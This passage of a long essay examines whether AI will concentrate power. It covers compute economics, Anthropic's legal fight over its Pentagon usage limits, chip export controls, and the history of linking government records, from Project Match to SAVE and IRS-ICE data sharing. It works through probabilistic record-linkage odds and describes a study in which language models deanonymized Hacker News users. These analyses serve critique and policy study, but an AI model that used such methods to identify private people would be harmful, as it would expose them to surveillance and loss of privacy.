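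If two countries had equally good models but one had seven times as much compute, that country would be more powerful because it could run far more copies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for the text that models produce appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. As long as that is true, a country's or company's hardware limits how widely it can use even an excellent model.

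### Who earns the profit

The economic case for concentration rests on fixed costs. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have argued that economies of scale could push the market for foundation models towards a few firms, although they found fierce competition when they wrote. A developer pays for training once, however many customers the model has, and then pays a little more for every answer. If training costs *F*, serving one unit costs *c* and the firm sells *q* units, the average cost of a unit is:

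*F*/*q* + *c*

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that training a model costs $2 billion and processing a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) costs $4. A firm that sells a billion batches of a million tokens spends $6 on each, including training. A rival with a quarter of the sales spreads the same training cost over fewer batches, so it spends $12 on each and cannot match the leader's price. The saving comes from sharing one model among many customers, so unlike the saving in Grosch's law, it would exist even if large computers were no more efficient than small ones. The argument is closer to Greenberger's point about the supervisory program of a computer utility.

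Fixed costs have also been rising. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in early 2023, according to the same issue of Epoch's newsletter. Few new competitors could spend that much.

However, a lead in AI loses value quickly. If the smaller firm in the example waits until better methods let it train an equally good model for a quarter of the cost, its average cost also falls to $6. By then the leader has to pay for another training run or lose the customers who want the best model. The smaller firm can also save money by imitating the leader, since it can see which approaches worked, hire people who tried them and study the answers the leader's model gives. A company can even use an open-weight model to sell a service without training anything. The big cloud companies offer such models alongside those from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a customer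 can often change models without changing cloud provider.

Prices give some support to this view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, considerably less than the model it replaced. Anthropic cut its price just as it moved into first place, which a company without serious competitors would have had less reason to do. But its costs may have fallen even further, and one price does not show who is making money.

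Some of the profit may go to companies that never had the best model. Google and Meta credit AI for recent growth in their advertising businesses, and cloud companies rent computing power to whichever developers are ahead. This weakens the argument's claim that profit follows from leading in models, but supports its broader suggestion that chip owners will do well. Chip sellers face competition, especially from Google's designs. Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, shipped twice as much compute in its third financial quarter of 2026 as in its second.

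### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute that began in 2025 tested whether a developer with one of the best models could tell a government what to do. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see directly how the department used the model.

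In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

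The department used two procurement laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts. In California it won on nearly every claim. On 27 August 2026 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the narrower of the two laws. By then the government had backed away from its main allegation, that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivering it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The court accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but said it could not use national security as "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

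Anthropic lost under the broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. The Act covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this does not require a bad motive. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch for Claude. The judges replied that the company still shaped the behaviour of every new version through training, and that the department could not keep using old versions for ever.

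Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The Act lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", so she thought the word meant deliberate subversion and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its own terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority said its ruling did not conflict with the California decision, because that case concerned a different law with a narrower definition.

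Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

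The dispute counts against the expectation that control of a model will become control of a government. Anthropic's ability to retrain Claude was part of the legal case for excluding it. The government was also in a stronger position because no developer was far ahead of the others. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised the same concerns. If Anthropic had been years ahead, removing Claude would have harmed the department much more. This shows how the inferences depend on one another, since a developer that cannot keep its lead will also find it harder to resist a government.

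Renting chips exposed Anthropic to further pressure. Amazon and Google, which supply most of its compute, also sell services to the Pentagon. Read literally, the ban on dealing with Anthropic could have cut the company off from its compute as well as its customers. The California court held that the ban went beyond what the law allowed.

Anthropic, however, kept its two restrictions, and the department gave itself up to 180 days to remove a product that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities". The department kept negotiating with the company after the ban and later discussed working with it on a newer model, Mythos. So a developer with an unusually good product can refuse a government's terms and still have some bargaining power, though much less than it would need to direct the government. The costs were also unequal. Anthropic said it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions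 or billions of dollars. When the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the label, it called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

We can't generalise far from one company and one unusually powerful state. The result might be different for a smaller country, or for a government that already relied on a developer's systems to carry out its orders. The case also doesn't show that AI will leave power dispersed. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, American officials will have a strong means of pressing developers to accept their terms, and an institution that was already powerful will gain more power, much as in the cities Kraemer and Dutton studied.

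### Choke points

Hardware is better evidence of where a government can apply pressure. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make, and the United States restricts what China can buy. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia, and conclude that export controls limit its best ways of catching up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing from each unit of memory as Huawei does by then, up from nearly three times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The memory figures imply a wider gap than 25 times, so the estimates are hard to reconcile exactly,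 but they all put Huawei a long way behind.

A government that controls such a bottleneck can also open it. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants the controls to stay, calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. A single licensing decision could therefore change the balance of hardware more than years of Chinese investment. The American government holds that power, which figures on chip ownership don't show.

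Large data centres are also difficult to hide. Cottier and Bye could estimate Horinger's capacity from the cooling equipment on its roofs, and a government with better satellites and the power to demand records should be able to do more. Regulators can therefore find the biggest users of compute and impose conditions on them, at least within their own territory. They have much less control over a model once its developer has published the weights. A government could stop Z.ai from buying chips, but it could not recall the copies of GLM 5.3 people have already downloaded.

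## Why did critics fear one central file when records could be linked?

An investigator can learn as much about a person from files kept in separate agencies as from one central file, as long as there is some way to tell which records belong to the same person. By the late 1970s the federal government was linking records about its own employees this way, without a central file. Many opponents of the National Data Center had pictured the danger as one computer holding everything the government knew about each person. The center was an easy target because Congress could stop it by not building it.

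### The picture and the plan

In the summer of 1966, newspapers wrote more about what the computer would contain than about how anyone would use it. A North Carolina paper expected it to grow until it held every citizen's life history, from school grades to police record and credit rating. Kraus also quotes a Pittsburgh editorial on the "evil potential" of a "centralized electronic card file". The next year the Daughters of the American Revolution, a patriotic society, condemned the plan for a "single machine-age information reservoir on every American citizen". Gallagher already found the government's existing records frightening, and Yorsz quotes him calling the thought of them "neatly bundled together into one compact package" appalling.

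Edgar Dunn, the Budget Bureau's consultant, thought linking records mattered more than storing them in one place. In his December 1965 report he wrote that "record association is the paramount need", meaning the ability to connect a record in one agency's file with related records in another's. The problem, he added, "does not reside in the assembly of records in a center". Each agency had its own formats and classifications. If one agency files people by number and another by name and address, nobody can tell which records describe the same person just by putting both tapes in the same room. If the formats are compatible, someone can carry a reel of tape across town and compare the records. Dunn therefore saw little reason to move most files. He proposed the name "National Data Service Center" so that people would not think of a warehouse.

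Dunn openly listed matching records among the center's functions, and the Kaysen task force later wanted standards that would allow "maximum cross-linking of different bodies of data". Critics could have used either passage to make a more accurate complaint. The economists wanted only statistics, but their research required linking records about the same person, just as compiling a dossier does. To find out whether job training raises earnings, for example, a researcher has to join each person's training record to their earnings record before removing the names.

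The people with the most experience of linking records doubted that it would work on a large scale. In January 1967 the Census Bureau told a committee of economists that, with the records and computers of the time, most government statistical records could not be matched and the rest would be very costly to match. This partly excuses the critics, since anyone who had asked the experts might have concluded that linkage was no threat. But the same doubts applied to a central file, which could not show a person's whole life until someone had matched the records in it. The Bureau had also already used tax and social security records to check the incomes people reported in the 1950 census, so linkage was possible for some purposes, and computing was getting cheaper every year.

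### Warnings about linked systems

In 1966, the RAND network engineer Paul Baran warned Gallagher's subcommittee that "a multiplicity of large, remote-access computer systems, if interconnected" could deprive people of their privacy. His warning, which Holt quotes in *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, did not mention a center.

In testimony quoted at length in a blog post, *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), Baran wanted precise rules for "cross-system interrogation" before connections between systems became widespread. He also wanted each system to record who had asked for information, and to alert a human operator if one source made an unusual number of inquiries across files. These safeguards apply to queries, so they would work the same way whether the files were in one building or fifty.

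Frank Horton, a Republican member of the subcommittee, asked whether Congress could require a computer that would give out only statistics. Baran replied that this might be possible if you knew every question you would ever want to ask, but that otherwise you had to keep the information in raw form. The economists could not avoid this problem, because the center's purpose was to let researchers ask new questions of old data.

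The following March, in *Remarks on the Question of Privacy*, Baran (1967) told a workshop on mental health that organisations would connect their systems to save money and improve performance, and that these systems would at first lack adequate safeguards. On this account, managers could bring about surveillance without wanting it, simply by seeking cheaper and better computing.

The same idea reached a mass audience in June 1968, when *Look* magazine published "The Computer Data Bank: Will It Kill Your Freedom?". Holt cites the article as an example of alarmist coverage, and fairly, since it asked readers to imagine a snooper with a computer finding out about their sister's illegitimate baby. But Kraus notes that it also made a much better point, which was that federal agencies could match their data with each other's, so a de facto data center existed whether or not the government set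 one up.

### Deciding whether two records match

Two records about the same person often disagree. People move house, change their names when they marry and give their details inconsistently, and clerks make typing errors. In *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, set out a general method for linking records despite these differences. They formalised work by the geneticist Howard Newcombe, who had been using computers to link Canadian birth and marriage records since the late 1950s.

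The method uses two probabilities for each field, such as surname or date of birth:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees when the two records belong to the same person.
- *u* is the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people.

If the field agrees, the ratio *m*/*u* measures how strongly this favours a match. Agreement on sex is weak evidence, because two strangers agree about half the time. Agreement on date of birth is strong evidence, because there are about 25,000 possible dates in a span of 68 years. If the fields are independent of each other, their ratios can be multiplied together:

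odds of a match = prior odds × (*m*₁/*u*₁) × (*m*₂/*u*₂) × …

The prior odds are the odds before comparing any fields. Suppose an investigator has one person's record and wants to find the same person in a file of 10 million people, where that person appears exactly once. A record picked at random has odds of about 1 to 10 million of being the right one. This table shows what happens as each field agrees, using invented but plausible values:

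| Field that agrees | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Odds of a match so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | 1 to 10,500 |
| Date of birth | 0.97 | 0.00004 | 24,250 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 4.6 to 1 |
| Postcode | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 9,000 | 41,000 to 1 |

If two records agree on surname, date of birth and sex, the odds that they belong to the same person are about 4.6 to 1, a probability of 82%. Among 10 million strangers, we should expect 0.2 to agree on all three by chance. The right record agrees on all three about 91% of the time, and 0.91 divided by 0.2 is about 4.6. Adding the postcode cuts the expected number of chance agreements to 0.00002, so the odds rise to about 41,000 to 1. None of these four facts is secret, and many ordinary forms ask for all of them.

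When a field disagrees, the odds of a match are multiplied by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). For surname this is about 0.05, so a disagreement divides the odds by twenty. If a woman has changed her surname but the other three fields agree, the odds are still about 2.2 to 1 that the records are hers.

Fellegi and Sunter's own rule does not need the prior odds. It uses two cut-offs for the combined ratio, based on how many false matches and missed matches the user will tolerate. The computer accepts pairs above the upper cut-off, rejects pairs below the lower one, and leaves the rest for a clerk. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same error rates leaves fewer pairs for the clerk.

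The figure of 41,000 to 1 is too high because real fields are not independent. Twin brothers who live with their parents, for example, agree on all four. The figure also assumes that the person is in the file. If only one in a hundred of the people an investigator looks up is in it, only about 5% of matches on the first three fields are correct. In a file of 200 million people, roughly the population of the United States at the time, a match on the same three fields would have only a 19% chance of being correct. A central file of the whole population would therefore have made linkage harder unless the records also contained better identifiers.

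The United States already had a better identifier in the social security number. Two strangers should almost never have the same nine-digit number, so this one field can replace several when matching records. The number is not essential for matching but makes it much easier, according to *Computer Matching To Detect Fraud, Waste, and Abuse*, a chapter of a 1986 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. From 1981, Congress required everyone in a household that received food stamps to have a social security number.

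### Project Match

A few states began comparing welfare rolls with wage records in the early 1970s. The first major federal match, Project Match, came in 1977, when Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, set out to find federal employees who were wrongly receiving Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a cash benefit for poor families. OTA dates the announcement to November, but on 23 September Jacobson (1977), in *Project Match*, had already told the government's personnel directors that Califano had announced the review and that the first step was complete in Washington, D.C. Jacobson was executive director of the Civil Service Commission, which held the payroll records.

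The department used a computer to compare a tape of federal employees with a tape of people on welfare and find social security numbers that appeared on both. Each match was called a hit. The employing agency then supplied more information about the person, and the local welfare office decided whether the payments were proper.

Jacobson attached a sample printout for an imaginary employee, Tim Doe. The payroll record gave his surname first and his full date of birth, along with details such as his salary and working hours. The welfare record gave his first name first, apparently only the month and year of his birth, and his home address and case number. This kind of incompatibility had worried Dunn and the Census Bureau, but it didn't matter here because the shared number linked the records.

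A pilot run covered the department's 6,000 employees in Washington. Time reported that it produced 216 hits, including 77 people who were not entitled to any welfare and 39 who were receiving too much. Comparing Washington's welfare roll with federal employees more generally produced over 1,700 hits. Jacobson warned that many of these people would prove entitled to their benefits, and told agencies not to act until someone had reviewed each case. The national comparison set 1.8 million civilian employees against welfare rolls in 21 states and found 26,334 hits, or about 1.5% of the employees. (OTA lists 18 states, New York City, the District of Columbia and parts of Virginia, also 21 places.) By March 1978 the project had identified 7,100 employees who might be ineligible, and officials had more information than they could follow up.

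Nobody assembled a complete file on anyone. The project checked whether 1.8 million people were on the other list, and more than 98% of them were not. OTA described computer matches as inherently mass investigations because they begin with a category of people rather than a suspect. In practice the category was usually welfare recipients or federal employees. The central-file image of a government that knows everything about each person is misleading, because a match can do a great deal of harm or good with two facts.

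### Blocking a building

Project Match went ahead without a National Data Center. The department borrowed tapes that other agencies already had and would have held with or without a center. Gallagher's subcommittee had wanted any center to keep its data in aggregate form and answer to an independent commission. These conditions were sensible for a center, but they would not have applied to two agencies comparing tapes.

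We should be careful about blaming the subcommittee for this error, which belongs to people who thought that keeping files apart would prevent them from being used together. The subcommittee was examining a particular proposal, so it had good reason to talk about a center. Gallagher also warned of the "regrouping" of personal information, which is close to linkage. When the Budget Bureau put off the plan in 1968, he was glad that a data bank would not soon join the "forces already at work" against individual freedom, so he evidently did not think the danger had passed. A Senate subcommittee surveyed the files agencies already held and found more than three billion records on individuals.

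By the mid-1970s Congress was also no longer concerned only with records kept in a single building. In 1974 it objected to FEDNET, a plan by two agencies to buy computers jointly, because the network might grow to connect all the government's modern computers. The agencies cancelled the network. The tax authorities then proposed moving taxpayers' accounts from one national computer center to ten regional ones. McKenzie writes in *Privacy Protection and Technology* that the system would have connected more than 8,000 interactive terminals. The government dropped this plan in 1978, and privacy was one of the main issues. Although the system would have been less centralised physically, opponents objected that it would have let more people reach the records.

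Elmer Staats (1978) pointed out in *Challenges of Protecting Personal Information in an Expanding Federal Computer Network Environment* that agencies could get central access to information by connecting their computers or by moving the data to one place. Staats headed the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Storage was no longer the obstacle. He quoted Herbert Grosch, of Grosch's law, who had calculated in 1974 that a machine small enough to fit in a lift could store a 500-word dossier on every American. Staats thought that, apart from cost and the difficulty of identifying some people, only the lack of central access prevented the government from compiling full dossiers.

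That may have been true of full dossiers, but Project Match, which used neither a network nor a shared building, was already showing how much agencies could do without central access. Even in 1986 agencies usually matched records using tapes, although OTA expected direct connections to become more common. Someone watching for a new building or network would have missed nearly all of the 553 matches that agencies told OTA they had carried out between 1980 and April 1985, using more than two billion separate records.

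Critics did eventually recognise that the danger lay in linking records. *In the Shadow of 1984* (Shattuck, 1984) treated combining data from unrelated tapes as an invasion of privacy in its own right. The privacy researcher Roger Clarke argued that such matching might even change the balance of power between citizens and the state. Congress passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act in 1988, 22 years after Baran had asked for rules on queries across files. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection* (Ortiz) explains that the Act was meant to increase administrative control and oversight of matching programmes.

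Holt thinks the image misdirected policy in another way. In her view, the fear of a state data bank kept legislators from noticing the companies that were collecting personal data, and these companies filled the gap when the center failed. Her first claim is persuasive, but the second is harder to accept, because a statistical center for economists would not have done the work of a credit bureau or a shop, and companies would have had the same reasons to collect data even if Congress had approved the center.

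### What a central file would have added

Where records are kept still matters, and the critics of 1966 were right to think that a central file would be worse in some respects than scattered ones.

One reason is that linking separate files could take more work than combining them in one center. The Ruggles committee counted 20 agencies with major data sets. If each pair of agencies needed its own arrangement for comparing files, they would have to make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 arrangements, whereas a center would have to convert only 20 sets of files. Working without a center did prove difficult when, from 1984, the federal government had states check applicants for AFDC, food stamps and Medicaid against other agencies' records. According to CLASP's *Data Matching Testimony* (2022), states had to mail magnetic tapes to the right agency and wait for others to come back. Federal inspectors found that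 the states thought this cumbersome and that the results often came too late to use.

But agencies could save the same money without a center. If all 20 adopted one format, as Dunn wanted, they would also need only 20 conversions. Reusing software lowers costs too. GAO testified to Congress that it had spent about $100,000 on a set of matching programs, which it then used on several audits and shared with two other agencies. Cost was a good protection against linkage in 1966, but nobody could expect it to last.

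Keeping files separate also gives the agency that holds them a chance to refuse to share them. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, an agency could pass on personal records without consent for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which it had collected them. Neither the Civil Service Commission nor the Defense Department wanted to release its tapes for Project Match. The Commission's general counsel objected that the payroll data had not been collected to detect welfare abuse, and that there was no evidence against the individuals. If the tapes had already been in a center open to Califano's department, his officials would not have had to ask. *Electronic Record Systems and the Privacy Act*, another chapter of the OTA study, attributes a similar argument to the committees that rejected the National Data Center. They accepted that scattered files were inefficient, but thought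 Congress could oversee them more easily than an efficient center.

However, both agencies gave way instead of using their vetoes. The Commission reasoned that Califano's department could have obtained the data under the Freedom of Information Act anyway, and the Defense Department declared the transfer a new routine use. The 1988 law required agencies to have data integrity boards to review proposed matches, but GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) found that the boards had not refused or cancelled any matches as a result of the new process. The need to ask permission did not stop Project Match, but it did force officials to put their reasons in writing, which helped outsiders to find out about the project and criticise it.

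The best argument against pooling is that it creates a single target. In a sermon at Washington Cathedral in September 1966, Canon Michael Hamilton asked what would happen if a tyrant gained power over the files. A tyrant could also order separate agencies to link their records, but this would take time and need more people to cooperate, some of whom might refuse or warn the public. A single target matters for ordinary crime too. McKenzie, an audit manager at GAO, thought the main threat to any set of records came from dishonest staff with permission to use them, and that concentrating data in computers increased the possible damage. In a linked system, though, a thief may be able to get in through the most careless agency. A well-guarded center might therefore lose data less often than linked agencies, but it could lose far more at once.

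Linking and pooling are also less separate than Dunn's argument suggests, because agencies that regularly match records have a reason to build files for matching. By 1986 they had created several. The Medicaid Management Information System combined records of patients, doctors and claims, and the tax authorities were planning a master file of everyone behind on a federal loan, to compare with tax returns.

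## How are government records joined in the AI era?

Since 2025 the United States government has connected records that its agencies used to keep apart. A federal judge has called one result a centralised database, which is partly right. Little of this work has needed AI. The citizenship and tax projects described below compared names, numbers and addresses, much as Project Match did in 1977. Language models can also link pieces of writing that share no identifying number.

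### The order on information silos

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14243* (2025). Its stated purpose is to remove barriers to sharing agency data so that the government can detect overpayments and fraud. Agency heads must give federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records for this purpose. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), adds that the order authorises both "sharing and consolidation" of records between agencies. The order also covers data from state programmes that receive federal money, even if the data are in a third party's database.

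Sharing could mean linking separate files, and consolidation could mean pooling them. The order allows either, but it does not set up a particular database or create a master file. It mainly weakens an agency's ability to refuse to share its records. The Civil Service Commission had that ability in 1977, although it gave way. A later president could revoke the order. In December 2025 Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, introduced *H.R. 6749* (2025) to make it a statute. For now, the order cannot override laws Congress has passed, and judges have decided the disputes over citizenship and tax records under those laws.

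### What happens in a SAVE query

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a system about 40 years old. Agencies originally used it to check whether noncitizens qualified for public benefits. Until 2025, users could look up only one person at a time and normally needed a DHS-issued identifying number. Most citizens born in the United States have no such number, so users could seldom find them in SAVE.

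DHS overhauled SAVE in May 2025, after another executive order called for a way to check voters' citizenship. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), issued in June, the system now covers citizens by birth, searches Social Security records, and accepts a whole list of people at once.

Federal, state, tribal and local agencies can use SAVE if they sign an agreement with DHS. A state election office, for example, uploads a file with each voter's name, date of birth and all or part of their Social Security number. SAVE sends these details to the Social Security Administration, which searches its master file. The reply shows whether the details match, and gives a citizenship code and any record of death. If the state supplied only the last four digits, the reply to DHS also includes the full number.

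If the code suggests the voter is a noncitizen and a DHS number is available, SAVE searches other federal systems and a person reviews the results. Otherwise, the state gets an automatic reply that the voter is a citizen, has died, or needs further checking. Under the standard agreement, the state must ask for proof of citizenship after any reply other than "U.S. citizen".

By September 2026, the government had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states this way and flagged 28,635 of them as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

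### Citizens flagged as foreigners

Some of those flags were wrong because Social Security's citizenship records can be out of date, a problem DHS knew about. Social Security collects citizenship information to run its own programmes. Someone who gets a number as a foreigner and later becomes a citizen does not have to report the change until they want a new card or claim a benefit, so the master file may list them as a noncitizen for decades. Internal DHS documents from July and September 2025 warned that "shortfalls in data accuracy" could cause false results, but the department still ran SAVE on the assumption that the data were accurate.

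Four naturalised citizens in Texas said in sworn statements to the court that the state had written to voters like them, asking for proof of citizenship within thirty days. Two of the four sent it and stayed on the roll. Texas cancelled the registrations of the other two, one of whom did not know it had happened. The state argued that it never removes anyone without checking further after a SAVE reply. That is true, but the further check was a letter that a busy person might miss.

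The best available figure for the error rate comes from Travis County, Texas, where an investigation found that 25% of the people SAVE had flagged as noncitizens had already proved their citizenship. The true share of wrong flags there may be higher, because some of the others could be citizens who had not yet shown proof. One county is a poor guide to 26 states, but if a quarter of all 28,635 flags were wrong, about 7,200 citizens would have been affected, or roughly one in 9,000 of the voters checked. Because very few noncitizens are on the rolls, a system can be wrong about very few voters overall and still be wrong about a large share of the people it flags.

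### The SAVE case

The League of Women Voters and a privacy group sued over the new system in September 2025. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan at first refused to suspend it because they had not shown that it would cause irreparable harm. By June 2026, states had used it to check their voter rolls and had cancelled registrations, and she set the overhaul aside. She held that it disclosed social security numbers in breach of the Social Security Act. She also ruled that checking voters was not a "routine use" of the records under the Privacy Act, because it was incompatible with running a benefits programme. DHS had also changed the system months before it published the required notice.

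An appeals panel voted two to one to leave her ruling in force, but the Supreme Court suspended it in September 2026. The majority objected that the ruling stopped federal officials from helping states investigate individual voters before the midterm elections. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a dissent joined by the other two liberal justices, criticised the majority for not considering the harm to naturalised citizens. The government could use the expanded SAVE again from late September, although the courts had not yet finally decided whether it was legal.

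### Is SAVE a master database?

Judge Sooknanan called the new SAVE a "centralized federal database". When the government asked her to suspend her ruling, it argued instead that each query involves two separate disclosures, one from Social Security to DHS and one from DHS to the state. She rejected this argument in July in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), mainly because the government had not made it earlier.

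The government's account of where the data are is more accurate. Social Security keeps the master file and uses it to answer queries from SAVE, and a query does not copy the whole file to DHS.

However, the judge's phrase is defensible as a description of what users can find out. Congress stated in the computer matching law of 1988 that nothing in the law authorised a national data bank that "combines, merges, or links" other agencies' information on individuals. By that definition, a system that links records can be a data bank wherever the records are stored.

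The old fear of a central file also fits SAVE better than it fit Project Match. SAVE can check 65 million voters because Social Security already has one file on most Americans, with their names, Social Security numbers, dates and places of birth, and citizenship codes. The file holds far less than the life history that newspapers imagined in 1966, but it is central and close to complete. The overhaul opened the file to election offices that previously could not search it through SAVE.

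Queries can also lead to new stores of data. States that upload their voter rolls are giving that information to the federal government, and NPR reports that the administration has been using SAVE in a project to compile lists of the adult citizens in each state. These lists would be much closer to a central file than a SAVE query is, though they would not be dossiers.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

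In July 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people whom ICE suspected of being in the country unlawfully. The IRS looked them up in its own records and sent ICE what it found. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that ICE had received 47,289 records by the time a judge stopped the practice. The phrase "master database" does not fit this use of tax records, because ICE officials did not need to be able to search the tax system themselves. But ICE received copies of the addresses, so a court order against further sharing does not by itself remove them from ICE's files.

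Congress restricted the sharing of tax information after the Watergate scandal. Among other conditions, an agency asking about a taxpayer must supply that person's address. This applies even when the agency is seeking an address, and it makes officials show that they already know something about the particular person. But the IRS accepted a request if the address field held any five- or nine-digit number, even one that was not a real ZIP code, so officials could meet the condition without knowing anything about where the person lived.

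A district court blocked the IRS-ICE taxpayer data sharing arrangement in November 2025. A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the decision on 8 September 2026, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". The panel found that the arrangement was likely to be unlawful, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, but the injunction is preliminary and the final ruling could differ.

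The ruling still allows ICE to ask for individuals' addresses if it meets the conditions, but meeting them 1.28 million times would take a great deal of work. Earlier in 2026 the same appeals court had rejected a challenge to the two agencies' underlying agreement, reasoning that courts cannot review a document explaining how officials will make disclosures that a statute already authorises.

### Linked records in Estonia and China

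Estonia joins its government records without a central store. Since 2001, its agencies have exchanged data through X-Road, which securely connects their separate databases. When an official requests a fact from another agency's register, the servers at each end sign and log the exchange. Records are easy to link because agencies use the same personal code for each resident across their registers. Estonian law forbids agencies to set up separate databases to collect the same data, so they are supposed to request it from each other.

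Estonians are protected mainly by rules on who may request which data, and by a state website where they can see which agencies have looked up their data in a number of registers. Baran proposed similar safeguards to Congress in 1966. An American critic that year might have found the personal code alarming and the absence of a center reassuring, but neither reaction would have been a good guide to how well people are protected. A future government could, however, relax the rules and keep the connections.

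China also holds much of its data in separate systems run by ministries, courts and local governments, but its citizens have much less protection from the state. Its social credit system is mostly a collection of blacklists and local schemes, although foreign reports have often described it as a single score for every citizen. The Supreme People's Court, for instance, keeps a list of people who have not obeyed court judgments, and they cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets. To enforce the ban, a ticket seller only has to check the passenger's identity number against the list. Decentralised storage can exist with limits like Estonia's or without them, as in China, so a forecaster learns little about surveillance from knowing that a country has no central file.

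### Linking people by what they write

All of these systems need an identifier, or at least a name and address. Forum posts, interview transcripts and caseworkers' notes often have neither. But somebody might mention in different posts that they are a nurse, moved from Leeds to Calgary and keep bees, and together these facts may describe only one person. As in Fellegi and Sunter's method, each detail that agrees raises the odds of a match. A language model can find these details in ordinary prose, so nobody has to enter them into database fields first.

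Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well a language model could identify people from their online posts. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. They then gave a summary of each user's posts to a language model that could search the web. It named 226 users correctly, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. In nearly all the other cases it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

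A second experiment began with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It had four steps:

- A language model summarised what each person had revealed about themselves.
- A program turned the summaries into lists of numbers, arranged so that similar summaries had similar numbers, and picked the 100 closest accounts.
- One model chose the likeliest of the 100, and a stronger model checked the choice.
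- The stronger model also rated its confidence, so that the researchers could discard doubtful matches.

When the researchers set the threshold so that 99% of the matches they kept were correct, the method found 45% of the people. An older method that compared structured facts such as employers and cities found 0.1%. Both experiments relied mainly on what people had written about and much less on their style, so disguising one's style would offer little protection.

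These people were easier to find than most, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because someone who links to their LinkedIn profile is not trying hard to hide. Everyone they looked for was also in the pool, which is the assumption that made matches look too certain in the earlier example of record linkage. If only a share *π* of the people are in the pool, the share of matches that are correct is:

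*πT* / (*πT* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*E*)

Here *T* is the share of people in the pool whom the method finds, *M* is the share of people in the pool whom it matches to the wrong account, and *E* is the share of people outside the pool whom it matches to somebody.

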